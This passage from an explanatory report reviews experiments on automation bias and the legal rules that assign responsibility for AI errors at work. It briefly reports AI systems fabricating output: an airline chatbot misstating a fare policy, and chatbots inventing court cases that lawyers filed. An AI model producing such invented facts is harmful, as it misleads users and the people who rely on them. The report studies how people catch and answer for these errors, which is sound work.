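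The experiment randomly varied effort, pay and first impressions. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate tenth of participants. The first three figures were all wrong for half the participants and all right for the rest.

Participants who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. That advantage disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) correctly cites the experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less often when doing so takes extra effort, but the extra effort didn't make participants less accurate overall. It could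 still do harm in an office where a missed error is much more serious than a false alarm.

Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. The bonus was a weak test of incentives, though, because it averaged only 7.5 pence per person, on top of a £1.95 fee.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical participants caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues didn't assign these attitudes, so something else about sceptical people may explain the result.

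Participants caught 82% of typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules on which emissions to count, even though the rules were on every screen. Similarly, the official who checked Deloitte's footnotes found the broken links but not the invented books.

Overall accuracy was also unimpressive, because someone who rejected all seven figures without reading the tables would have scored 57%. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the supposed AI made people better or worse at the task.

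### Teachers and wrong grades

For *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran a preregistered experiment with 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a suitable subject and a checklist showing which of its five answers were correct. The page already showed a grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI system. The teacher then gave a final grade.

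The grade of 5 was always wrong, because each teacher saw either work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, or work with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the grade the work deserved.

When the suggested grade was too low, teachers' grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from an AI, a raw difference of about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50.

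When the suggested grade was too high, the averages were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The interval ran from −0.63 to 0.41, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But a combined analysis found that the effect of the AI label differed between the two situations.

Teachers probably reacted more to the number than to its source. The suggested grade was three points off, and the average final grade was 1.4 to 1.9 points off even when the suggestion had a colleague's name on it. All the teachers could have worked out the fair grade from the checklist. But every group saw a suggestion, so we can't tell exactly how much of the gap the suggestion caused.

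Goulas and colleagues think much of the effect occurs because harshness makes an AI look competent. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because teachers rated the grader only after giving their own grade, and in both situations they rated the AI's ability below the colleague's.

Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that the teachers' "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Sceptics caught more errors in the study by Beck and colleagues, but that study compared them with enthusiasts, whereas Goulas and colleagues compared two labels across a mostly sceptical profession, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were younger or more confident with technology, which fits Beck and colleagues' result, though the differences between groups of teachers were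 uncertain.

If people treat severity as a sign of rigour, an insurance reviewer might be less likely to question a wrong denial than a wrong approval, though these experiments don't test that.

### Recommendations with written reasons

A vendor can offer to have its system explain each output. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), led from Harvard Business School, tested whether such explanations help reviewers. The 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. Seventy-two evaluators were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were mostly students. A timer gave everyone two and a half minutes per entry.

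OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry on five criteria. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: no AI, recommendations alone, and recommendations with written reasons. The table shows how often evaluators' decisions matched the AI's recommendation, which they did not see in the "No AI" condition.

| AI's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
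|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on factual criteria | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on criteria that call for opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The AI's reasons changed evaluators' behaviour mainly when it rejected an entry on a matter of opinion. Evaluators can check a factual objection against the application, but the claim that an idea isn't promising enough is harder to check, so a fluent explanation may be more persuasive in those cases. Experts were no more resistant to the AI than the other evaluators.

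Evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendations chose entries that outside judges rated higher than those chosen by either of the other groups, so agreeing with the AI wasn't necessarily a mistake. Lane and colleagues had made the AI strict because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half the entries. It passed 42% of them, while evaluators without AI passed 68%.

In a later paper based on 3,002 decisions, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane and colleagues report that people given AI recommendations, with or without written reasons, did better than people working alone. Adding written reasons increased compliance but not quality, and may have led evaluators to reject more unconventional entries with high potential. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) describes all 228 participants as experienced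 evaluators, but 113 of them were undergraduates on a business course.

MIT Solve is considering letting software automatically filter out the weakest applications. It says in *Did AI Get It Right?* that it will keep guarding against wrong rejections and isn't ready to use the AI's reasons in feedback to applicants.

Other research also gives little support to explanations as a general remedy. Communications of the ACM describes a 2021 study by the University of Washington and Microsoft which found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct.

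Explanations improved accuracy in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. According to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% of questions right, while those who also saw an explanation from a language model got 72.5%. The AI alone scored 60%. Even with the explanation, participants corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes. The explanation may have helped more than a written opinion about a business idea because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument.

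### Earlier work on accountability and attention

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, gave participants a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of the problems the aid had overlooked and followed its wrong advice less often.

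Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found that making professional pilots accountable within the experiment had no significant effect. A researcher's reminder may add little when a job already carries serious responsibility. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, possibly because careful pilots feel more accountable.

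Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, studied whether people pay less attention when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters no AI, a weaker AI, a better one or a perfect one, and told them which kind they had.

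Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept its choice automatically than those with the weaker AI. Dell'Acqua concludes that their assessments were also less accurate. The effect came from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better.

The loss of accuracy was small, however. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI led to significantly worse results only on a measure that took account of the recruiters' confidence, and only narrowly. The descriptions given to recruiters also called the researchers "very pleased" with one system and "pleased" with the other, so the wording may have mattered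 as much as the stated accuracy.

Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. That seems fair, since the experiment gives reasonable evidence that people put in less time and effort when they hear that a system is good, but weak evidence that the final decisions get worse.

Beck and colleagues found that participants checked no differently after three correct figures in a row than after three wrong ones. A manager's description of a system may therefore affect reviewers more than their first few experiences with it. In newer work described by Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that more reliable AI can make it harder and more expensive to motivate the people overseeing it.

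### Time, workload, pay and rank

Few experiments vary the pressures that Cigna's doctors or Amazon's engineers described. To find out how a quota affects checking, researchers would have to give similar reviewers different quotas and compare how many errors they miss. None of the main experiments above did this.

A 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, cited by Beck and colleagues, found that people stay closer to an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. In Beck and colleagues' own data, slower participants missed fewer errors after adjustment for other characteristics, but they also raised more false alarms, and the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Participants chose their own pace, so this doesn't show what would happen if an employer halved everyone's time. Lane and colleagues gave everybody the same two and a half minutes, which rules out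 comparing time limits.

The closest evidence on workload comes from workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025). Experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants had better experiences when they focused on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to grade too generously. The workshops had no comparison group with fewer answers, so they show how people experience a heavy workload but not how many errors it causes.

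Most experiments on pay test bonuses for good work, and their results are mixed. Beck and colleagues cite one study of online work in which performance pay increased engagement and two that found no effect. Prolific's flat fees are more like a company's rewards for speed, because someone who finishes in half the time doubles their hourly rate and can start another study. The median participant had already completed 523 tasks on the site. But everyone in the experiment had the same incentive to hurry, so the experiment can't show how much that incentive mattered.

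The effect of rank is harder to study because a volunteer who rejects an AI's answer doesn't have to explain the delay to a boss, and won't be put on an improvement plan, as Debby Day was at Cigna. Lane and colleagues compared experts with students, and Goulas and colleagues compared an AI with a colleague, but neither study tested a junior employee checking output that a senior manager wanted approved. A company could run a good experiment on workload by planting errors in harmless test files and randomly varying reviewers' quotas. It would need to promise not to use the results against individual reviewers, because otherwise they would work unusually carefully until the test ended.

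### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer is one of the better-supported remedies. In an online experiment with 199 participants, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait that Harvard's engineering school describes in its account of the group's research.

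*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-review tool that requires reviewers to complete their own assessment first. The tool then shows it beside the AI's and highlights the differences. Some of the MIT Solve staff whom Lane and colleagues interviewed also wanted to form an opinion before seeing the recommendation. The drawback is that reviewers have to redo the original work. A bank that wanted to keep most of the time saved by automation could use this method only on a random sample of loan memos and on its largest loans.

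Planted errors are useful for measuring how well reviewers catch mistakes, but it is less clear that they make reviewers more careful. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, three wrong figures at the start had no lasting effect, perhaps because participants who missed them didn't realise the AI had been wrong. Companies that plant errors should probably tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading planted errors through a task, but didn't test this.

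Another reason to plant errors is that people overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Four of the seven scored figures in the emissions experiment were wrong, and every teacher in the Greek experiment saw a wrong grade. Reviewers of a system that is wrong 2% of the time could well do worse than the participants in those two experiments.

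Companies can also require reviewers to give reasons, but requiring them only for disagreements can discourage reviewers from disagreeing. In the emissions experiment, people who had to type a correction whenever they disagreed with the AI disagreed less often. An employer who demands a paragraph for every override but one click for every approval creates the same incentive. Requiring a short reason for both would remove the difference in effort, though reviewers might paste in the same sentence each time. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the output and another correct whatever the first rejects, but they tested neither this arrangement nor requiring reasons for both decisions.

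Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research suggesting that people may rely less on wrong advice if checking it becomes easier or more worthwhile, but that explanations alone usually don't help. A link to the right page of a borrower's accounts might therefore help a loan reviewer more than a longer summary.

The evidence on accountability is mixed, as the results for students and pilots show, and its effect probably depends on what people have to answer for. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on judgement in general and concluded that accountability is most likely to encourage careful, self-critical thinking when people know in advance that they will have to explain their decision process to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. Accountability for the outcome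 alone is less promising. For example, a loan reviewer who answers only for defaults may reject any doubtful application.

Their review predates today's AI tools, and the recent experiments described here don't compare holding reviewers accountable for how they check with holding them accountable for the outcome. For now, a company has reasonable but indirect grounds for asking reviewers what they checked instead of only counting the errors they missed.

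### Rejecting good advice

Being more suspicious of automated output doesn't always improve people's decisions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists did no better on average when they saw an AI's predictions, although additional information about the patient helped. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

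They also mistakenly treated the prediction and their own information as independent. If a radiologist and an AI both notice the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had found a different sign of disease. Someone can therefore be too sceptical of an AI in most cases and still give too much weight to its agreement.

The LSAT participants who saw only the AI's answer made the same basic mistake as the radiologists. They accepted only 62.5% of its correct answers and scored well below the AI. With explanations, participants must have accepted at least 87% of its correct answers to reach their score. Most of the improvement came from accepting good advice, though they also corrected more of the AI's mistakes.

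Collins makes a similar criticism of the recruitment experiment. The better AI was right 85% of the time, so the recruiters who worked with it would have scored about ten points higher by accepting every recommendation. He thinks the recruiters stayed too involved, and that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. As with loans, his argument is strong only where the employer can measure the outcome, and it is weaker if the recruiter can learn something the AI doesn't know, for example by phoning a former employer.

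A company that tracks only missed errors will overlook cases where reviewers replace a correct output with a wrong one. It should count both, because training that makes reviewers more suspicious can reduce missed errors while increasing these wrong corrections.

### Do online tasks tell us about people at work?

Experiments that recruit people online may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, who had no stake in the subject or knowledge of it. Some were predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs found much weaker evidence of automation bias or none.

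However, expertise doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. The Greek teachers were grading work in their own field and still left harsh grades too low. MIT Solve's experts followed the AI as much as the students did, while the radiologists relied on theirs too little. Professionals differ in what they know, how good their system is and whether they can check its output, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

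An online worker paid per task may also resemble a hurried employee more closely than a radiologist in a study does. Both gain by finishing quickly, and neither is likely to see the harm from an error. The employee has training, colleagues and a reputation to protect, which should make her more careful, but she also has a boss and may have hundreds of similar files to clear each week. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their ten tables may have been too few to show the effects of fatigue, and the teachers in Greece reviewed a single exercise with a wrong grade. These studies are better evidence about how people react to a suggestion than about how many errors a claims department will miss after months with a new system.

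## Who answers for the error: managers, companies, signatories and the law

Managers disagree about who should answer for an AI system's mistakes at work. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents a survey that Wharton researchers and the market research firm GBK Collective released on 13 October. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports that, of more than 1,000 business leaders surveyed, about a quarter blamed the employee using the AI, about a quarter blamed that employee's manager, and a similar share blamed the company's risk team. Around 10% blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure. The law is clearer about who pays, but it often doesn't specify who inside the company must explain what happened.

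### Whom managers blame

*AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news article in Báo Hà Tĩnh that draws on Bloomberg's coverage, asks who should take responsibility if a chatbot makes a significant mistake. The best answer depends on who could have prevented the mistake.

In one of Entrepreneur's examples, an employee at a large US retailer used AI to automate customer emails, but the instructions contained an error. Within six hours, over 18,000 people had received emails about refunds and cancellations that weren't real. The employee is the obvious person to blame, but a manager who refused time for a trial run, or a risk team that let the system send thousands of emails without a limit, would have contributed at least as much. The example comes from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, and she didn't name the retailer.

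Most of the managers surveyed keep a person in the process. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh, 48% let AI do work that somebody must approve, 35% use it for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks. The disagreement therefore extends well beyond systems that act alone. Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior executives who is responsible, they most often say they haven't thought about it.

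The answers a survey offers also affect its results. In a survey of UK business leaders by the research company GWI, 34% said responsibility for a bad AI-informed decision is shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee using the output, according to ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. The answers reported from Wharton's survey include neither shared responsibility nor the organisation as a whole. Some of the managers who blamed the risk team might have chosen one of those if it had been offered.

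Even calling AI software an "employee" can shift blame away from a manager. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes a Boston University study that presented the same kind of system either as a tool or as an "AI employee". Among managers whose firms had already made AI agents part of the organisation, the "AI employee" label cut the share of accountability they assigned to the manager by about 9 percentage points and raised the AI system's share by about 8, although the system can't answer for errors.

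Companies may find it hard to assign blame for AI errors because it is unclear who has authority over AI. Gerut (2026), in *Companies are spending trillions on AI*, reports that only 34% of top executives in a survey by the consultancy Pearl Meyer said it was consistently clear who makes decisions about AI, compared with 53% of board members. Some boards may therefore believe that somebody is in charge when the executives aren't sure.

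### The company pays: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Courts usually start with the company, so the injured person does not have to work out which employee or machine made the mistake. Jake Moffatt booked an Air Canada flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested that customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare retroactively. Employees later said customers could not, and Moffatt claimed the C$880 difference, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

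Air Canada admitted that its chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, Business Law Today reports. The airline still refused to pay, arguing that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot.

The case went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong or misleading, that the airline was negligent in giving it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss.

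The tribunal found for Moffatt on every point in February 2024. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The case became famous for the tribunal's answer to the airline's other argument. The tribunal wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, so the airline was as responsible for its answers as for anything else on the site. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, describes the decision as applying a well-established principle to a new technology.

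A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Air Canada decision concerned a simple factual error. It also gave the airline little financial reason to test its chatbot. If the same error had cost 1,000 customers C$650 each, and 20 of them had sued and won C$812 each, Air Canada would have paid C$16,240 for C$650,000 of harm, or 2.5%. Company liability deters careless automation only if enough people notice the error and think it worth pursuing, or if a regulator or class action combines their claims.

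The tribunal also did not need to find out who had launched the chatbot, or whether anyone had tested it, before awarding Moffatt the money.

### One person signs: false citations in court

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each filing in US federal civil cases, or the party to sign if there is no lawyer. The signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. A judge can penalise the signer for a false certification and normally holds the law firm responsible too. This requirement is stricter than the one in the loan example, where the credit director signed to approve the memo but didn't certify that she had verified it.

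In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in 2023, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim and copied cases it had invented into a court filing. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca hadn't read the cases. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had known for decades, much as a manager trusts a reliable analyst. The judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000 jointly. LoDuca's trust in his colleague was no defence, because he had his own duty to check what he signed.

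In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), three lawyers signed a filing that cited eight nonexistent cases. A Wyoming judge fined the lawyer who had drafted it with AI $3,000 and the other two, who hadn't read it, $1,000 each. The judge based each fine on what that lawyer had done, as Bovens recommends.

Large firms with formal safeguards make the same mistakes. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prominent US law firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge after opposing lawyers found false AI-generated citations in one of its filings. The firm said its lawyers hadn't followed its policies on AI use, and that a second review had also missed the errors.

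It isn't clear that signatures have reduced false citations. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about invented AI material. It held a handful of cases from 2023 and passed 1,000 in early 2026. But lawyers' use of AI grew over the same years, and opponents learned to look for fakes. Many of the cases also involve people representing themselves. To measure the effect of a signature, researchers would need to compare the rates of false citations in AI-assisted filings with and without a personal duty to check, and the database doesn't provide those rates.

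Some judges have concluded that modest fines don't work. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from July 2025, the judge removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the bar authorities, reasoning that fines and embarrassment weren't enough because the number of offenders kept growing. In March 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each.

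Simple arithmetic supports those judges. Suppose a lawyer needs two and a half hours to look up every case in a brief, at $400 an hour, so the check costs $1,000. If 5% of unchecked AI-assisted briefs contain an invented case and the court learns of half of them, checking saves her only $125 in expected fines when the fine is $5,000. Getting caught would have to cost her $40,000 for the check to break even. Losing a client or being removed from a case could easily cost that much, which is probably why conscientious firms care more about publicity than fines.

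The signature does make it easier to get an explanation afterwards. A judge can order the signer into court within days and ask who did the research, who read it and when. In the Deloitte case, by contrast, the public still doesn't know what the responsible partner read before the report went out.

### A clinician must decide: California and Medicare

California requires more than a signature in health insurance. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use software when they review whether care is medically necessary, but the software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software can't rely solely on data about a group of patients, and state regulators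 can inspect it.

A clinic might code a $350 vitamin D test for tiredness when the insurer's list accepts only osteoporosis. Software can approve the claim at once, but if it finds a mismatch, the statute requires a clinician to look beyond the codes before the insurer can refuse payment on medical grounds. Comparing the two codes and signing denials in a batch wouldn't be enough. A clinician who checks the patient's record might find an old fracture and approve the test.

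A rule against quick denials could help patients even if the reviewer never opens the file. Cigna used to pay many cheap claims because a proper review cost more than the test. If quick denials are illegal, an insurer again has to choose between an expensive review and paying the claim, and for cheap tests it will often pay. Some of those payments will be for tests that patients didn't need, which is a drawback of the rule.

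Senate Bill 1120 doesn't set a minimum time for each review, so a clinician who glances at the record for twenty seconds might technically comply. It also doesn't apply to employers' self-funded health plans, which fall under federal law and cover most Americans insured through work. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 limits deference more strictly. It requires the medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, which would include a nurse's as well as a computer's.

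Since the 2024 coverage year, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base medical-necessity decisions on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's history, her doctors' recommendations and their clinical notes. A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review a denial. If a patient is forecast to need 17 days in a nursing home, the insurer can reassess her on day 17, but it can't stop paying merely because that day has arrived. The government proposed additional rules on AI in November 2024 but left them out of the final version in April 2025, so these general requirements still mainly govern insurers' use of AI.

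These rules help patients who can prove what the reviewer did, but patients rarely can without the insurer's logs, and the plaintiffs suing Cigna and UnitedHealth have needed years of litigation to reach such records. A rule requiring insurers to report median review times and the share of the software's recommendations that clinicians reject would let a regulator spot mass approval much sooner. The regulator could use a low rejection rate to decide which files to sample, though the rate alone wouldn't prove deference, since the software might usually be right.

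### A person must be able to intervene: European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

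Under official guidance from European data protection authorities, a bank cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions merely by having an employee press a button after the computer has rejected an applicant. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and has to consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected another argument for avoiding responsibility in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score that led a lender to refuse her a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

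The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court based its ruling on the agency's real authority rather than the lender's formal authority. If it had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman might have had nobody to question, because the agency would have said it made no decision and the lender couldn't have explained a formula it didn't know.

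The test is harder to apply when reviewers do some work of their own. Loan officers who follow a score in 97 of 100 cases may be deferring to it, or they may have examined every file and agreed. Evidence of how they handled the files would help show which, such as whether they ever asked for documents that the scoring system hadn't used, or caught wrong scores that the bank had planted.

The EU AI Act tries to make good oversight possible before errors occur. Article 14 requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the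 necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Knowing about automation bias may not help much. The Greek teachers distrusted AI and still left its harsh grades too low. The requirement for authority and support looks more useful, but the Act doesn't specify how much time each case needs, and "support" could mean anything from a second reviewer to a help page.

A stop button also works best when one recognisable action causes the harm. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that people authorise a task, while an agent asks them to approve individual operations, and the damage comes from the combined result of those operations. A user might approve 47 reasonable-looking steps without ever approving that result. Oversight of an agent should therefore replace some step-by-step approvals with a few points at which a person reviews the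 result so far.

The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. It doesn't cover most of the work in the company cases. A loan to an incorporated furniture maker, a consultant's footnotes and a change to a shopping site's code would ordinarily fall outside it, even if staff reviewed them carelessly.

### The rules in December 2026

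| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 11 | The signer of a court filing makes a reasonable inquiry first | In force |
| California SB 1120 | A clinician decides medical-necessity denials | In force since January 2025 |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Decisions rest on the individual patient, and a qualified professional reviews denials | In force since the 2024 coverage year |
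| GDPR Article 22 | Limits and safeguards for solely automated decisions about people | In force since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act Article 14 | High-risk systems allow effective human oversight | Not yet binding for the listed uses: EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| UK senior managers regime | Named managers take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas | In force for banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019 |

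One part of the EU AI Act that did take effect on 2 August 2026 requires companies to tell people when they are talking to AI. Observer's *A.I. Needs an Audit Trail. It Also Needs Someone to Own It* (2026) compares such disclosures to investment prospectuses, which most customers didn't read and couldn't have evaluated if they had. Likewise, labelling the chatbot wouldn't have corrected the wrong answer it gave Moffatt.

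### When the company pays and nobody inside answers

Suppose an insurer's claims director cuts the time for each review from ten minutes to two, which saves $3 million a year. After three years, patients sue over wrong denials, and the company settles for $5 million without admitting fault, which still leaves it $4 million better off. The director has collected three bonuses for meeting his savings target and may have moved to another firm. The company has paid the settlement, but nobody has had to explain why two minutes was considered enough time for a review.

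There are good reasons to make the company pay first. It has the money, it received the savings, and an injured patient shouldn't have to work out who in its chain of command was responsible. Most employees couldn't pay, and few would accept a reviewer's job if one missed error could bankrupt them. Tim Sanders of the software marketplace G2, quoted in IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025), expects liability to fall on companies rather than on a single employee, except for gross negligence, though he notes that he isn't a lawyer.

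But company liability changes a manager's behaviour only if the company passes the consequences on to the manager. The board can ask who set the target, take back a bonus or require a new process. It can also dismiss the last reviewer who handled the file, making that person the "moral crumple zone" who takes the blame for the director's decision. The injured patient and the court usually have no say in this choice.

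Shareholders have a limited remedy. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where a court held in a 2023 case involving McDonald's that senior officers, like directors, have a duty to respond to warning signs in their areas. But shareholders must show that an officer acted in bad faith, such as by knowingly ignoring the warnings, and merely setting too tight a target wouldn't be enough.

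In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)*, Donna Wilczek of the finance software company Basware gives a better rule for companies' internal use: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." In her view, an executive who approves an AI agent's role answers for that design, while an employee who reviews an exception answers only for the decision she could really make. In the same article, Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make recommends that every important AI process have a named owner who can change or suspend it. Both work for companies that sell automation, but their advice would put more responsibility on their customers' executives than a simple requirement for human approval does.

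### Named senior managers in British finance

Britain has made a version of this rule compulsory in finance. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas she is responsible for. Regulators can act against her personally if her firm breaks a rule in one of those areas and they can show that she didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

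In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them couldn't use their accounts afterwards. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022, but that fine didn't settle whether its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was personally at fault. In 2023 they fined him £81,620 because he hadn't made sure that the supplier running the platform was ready, and had relied too much on its assurances without investigating enough himself.

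The same duty could apply to a lender's AI system. A senior manager can't check every loan memo, but she can ask for the system's error rate, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and the number of files each reviewer handles. If she never asks, it is hard to argue that she took reasonable steps. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain what senior managers must do about AI, because neither firms nor managers had enough clarity.

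Regulators have fined few people under the regime, so the threat of a penalty is weaker than the written duty suggests. The regime may also encourage managers to collect proof that they were careful, at the expense of finding errors. It covers only financial firms in Britain, including insurers, so a claims director at an American health insurer, an airline's head of customer service or a consulting partner can run an automated process without being subject to it.

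### Contracts that shift the loss

A company can try to pass its losses to the vendor through an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it if somebody sues. Observer points out that this doesn't prevent the lawsuit and that the contract almost certainly caps the payment. The contract also doesn't bind regulators or the company's customers, who never signed it. Sanders told IT Brew that some vendors may seek indemnities from the companies that buy their systems, and that buyers should negotiate these terms.

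Suppose a bank pays a vendor $200,000 a year for a system, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The system handles seasonal businesses badly, which will cost the bank $1.5 million. The vendor could fix the fault for $300,000. That would save the two companies a combined $1.2 million, but the vendor would be spending $300,000 to avoid paying $200,000. The vendor will therefore leave the fault in place unless the bank knows about it and offers to pay for the repair, or the vendor fears for its reputation.

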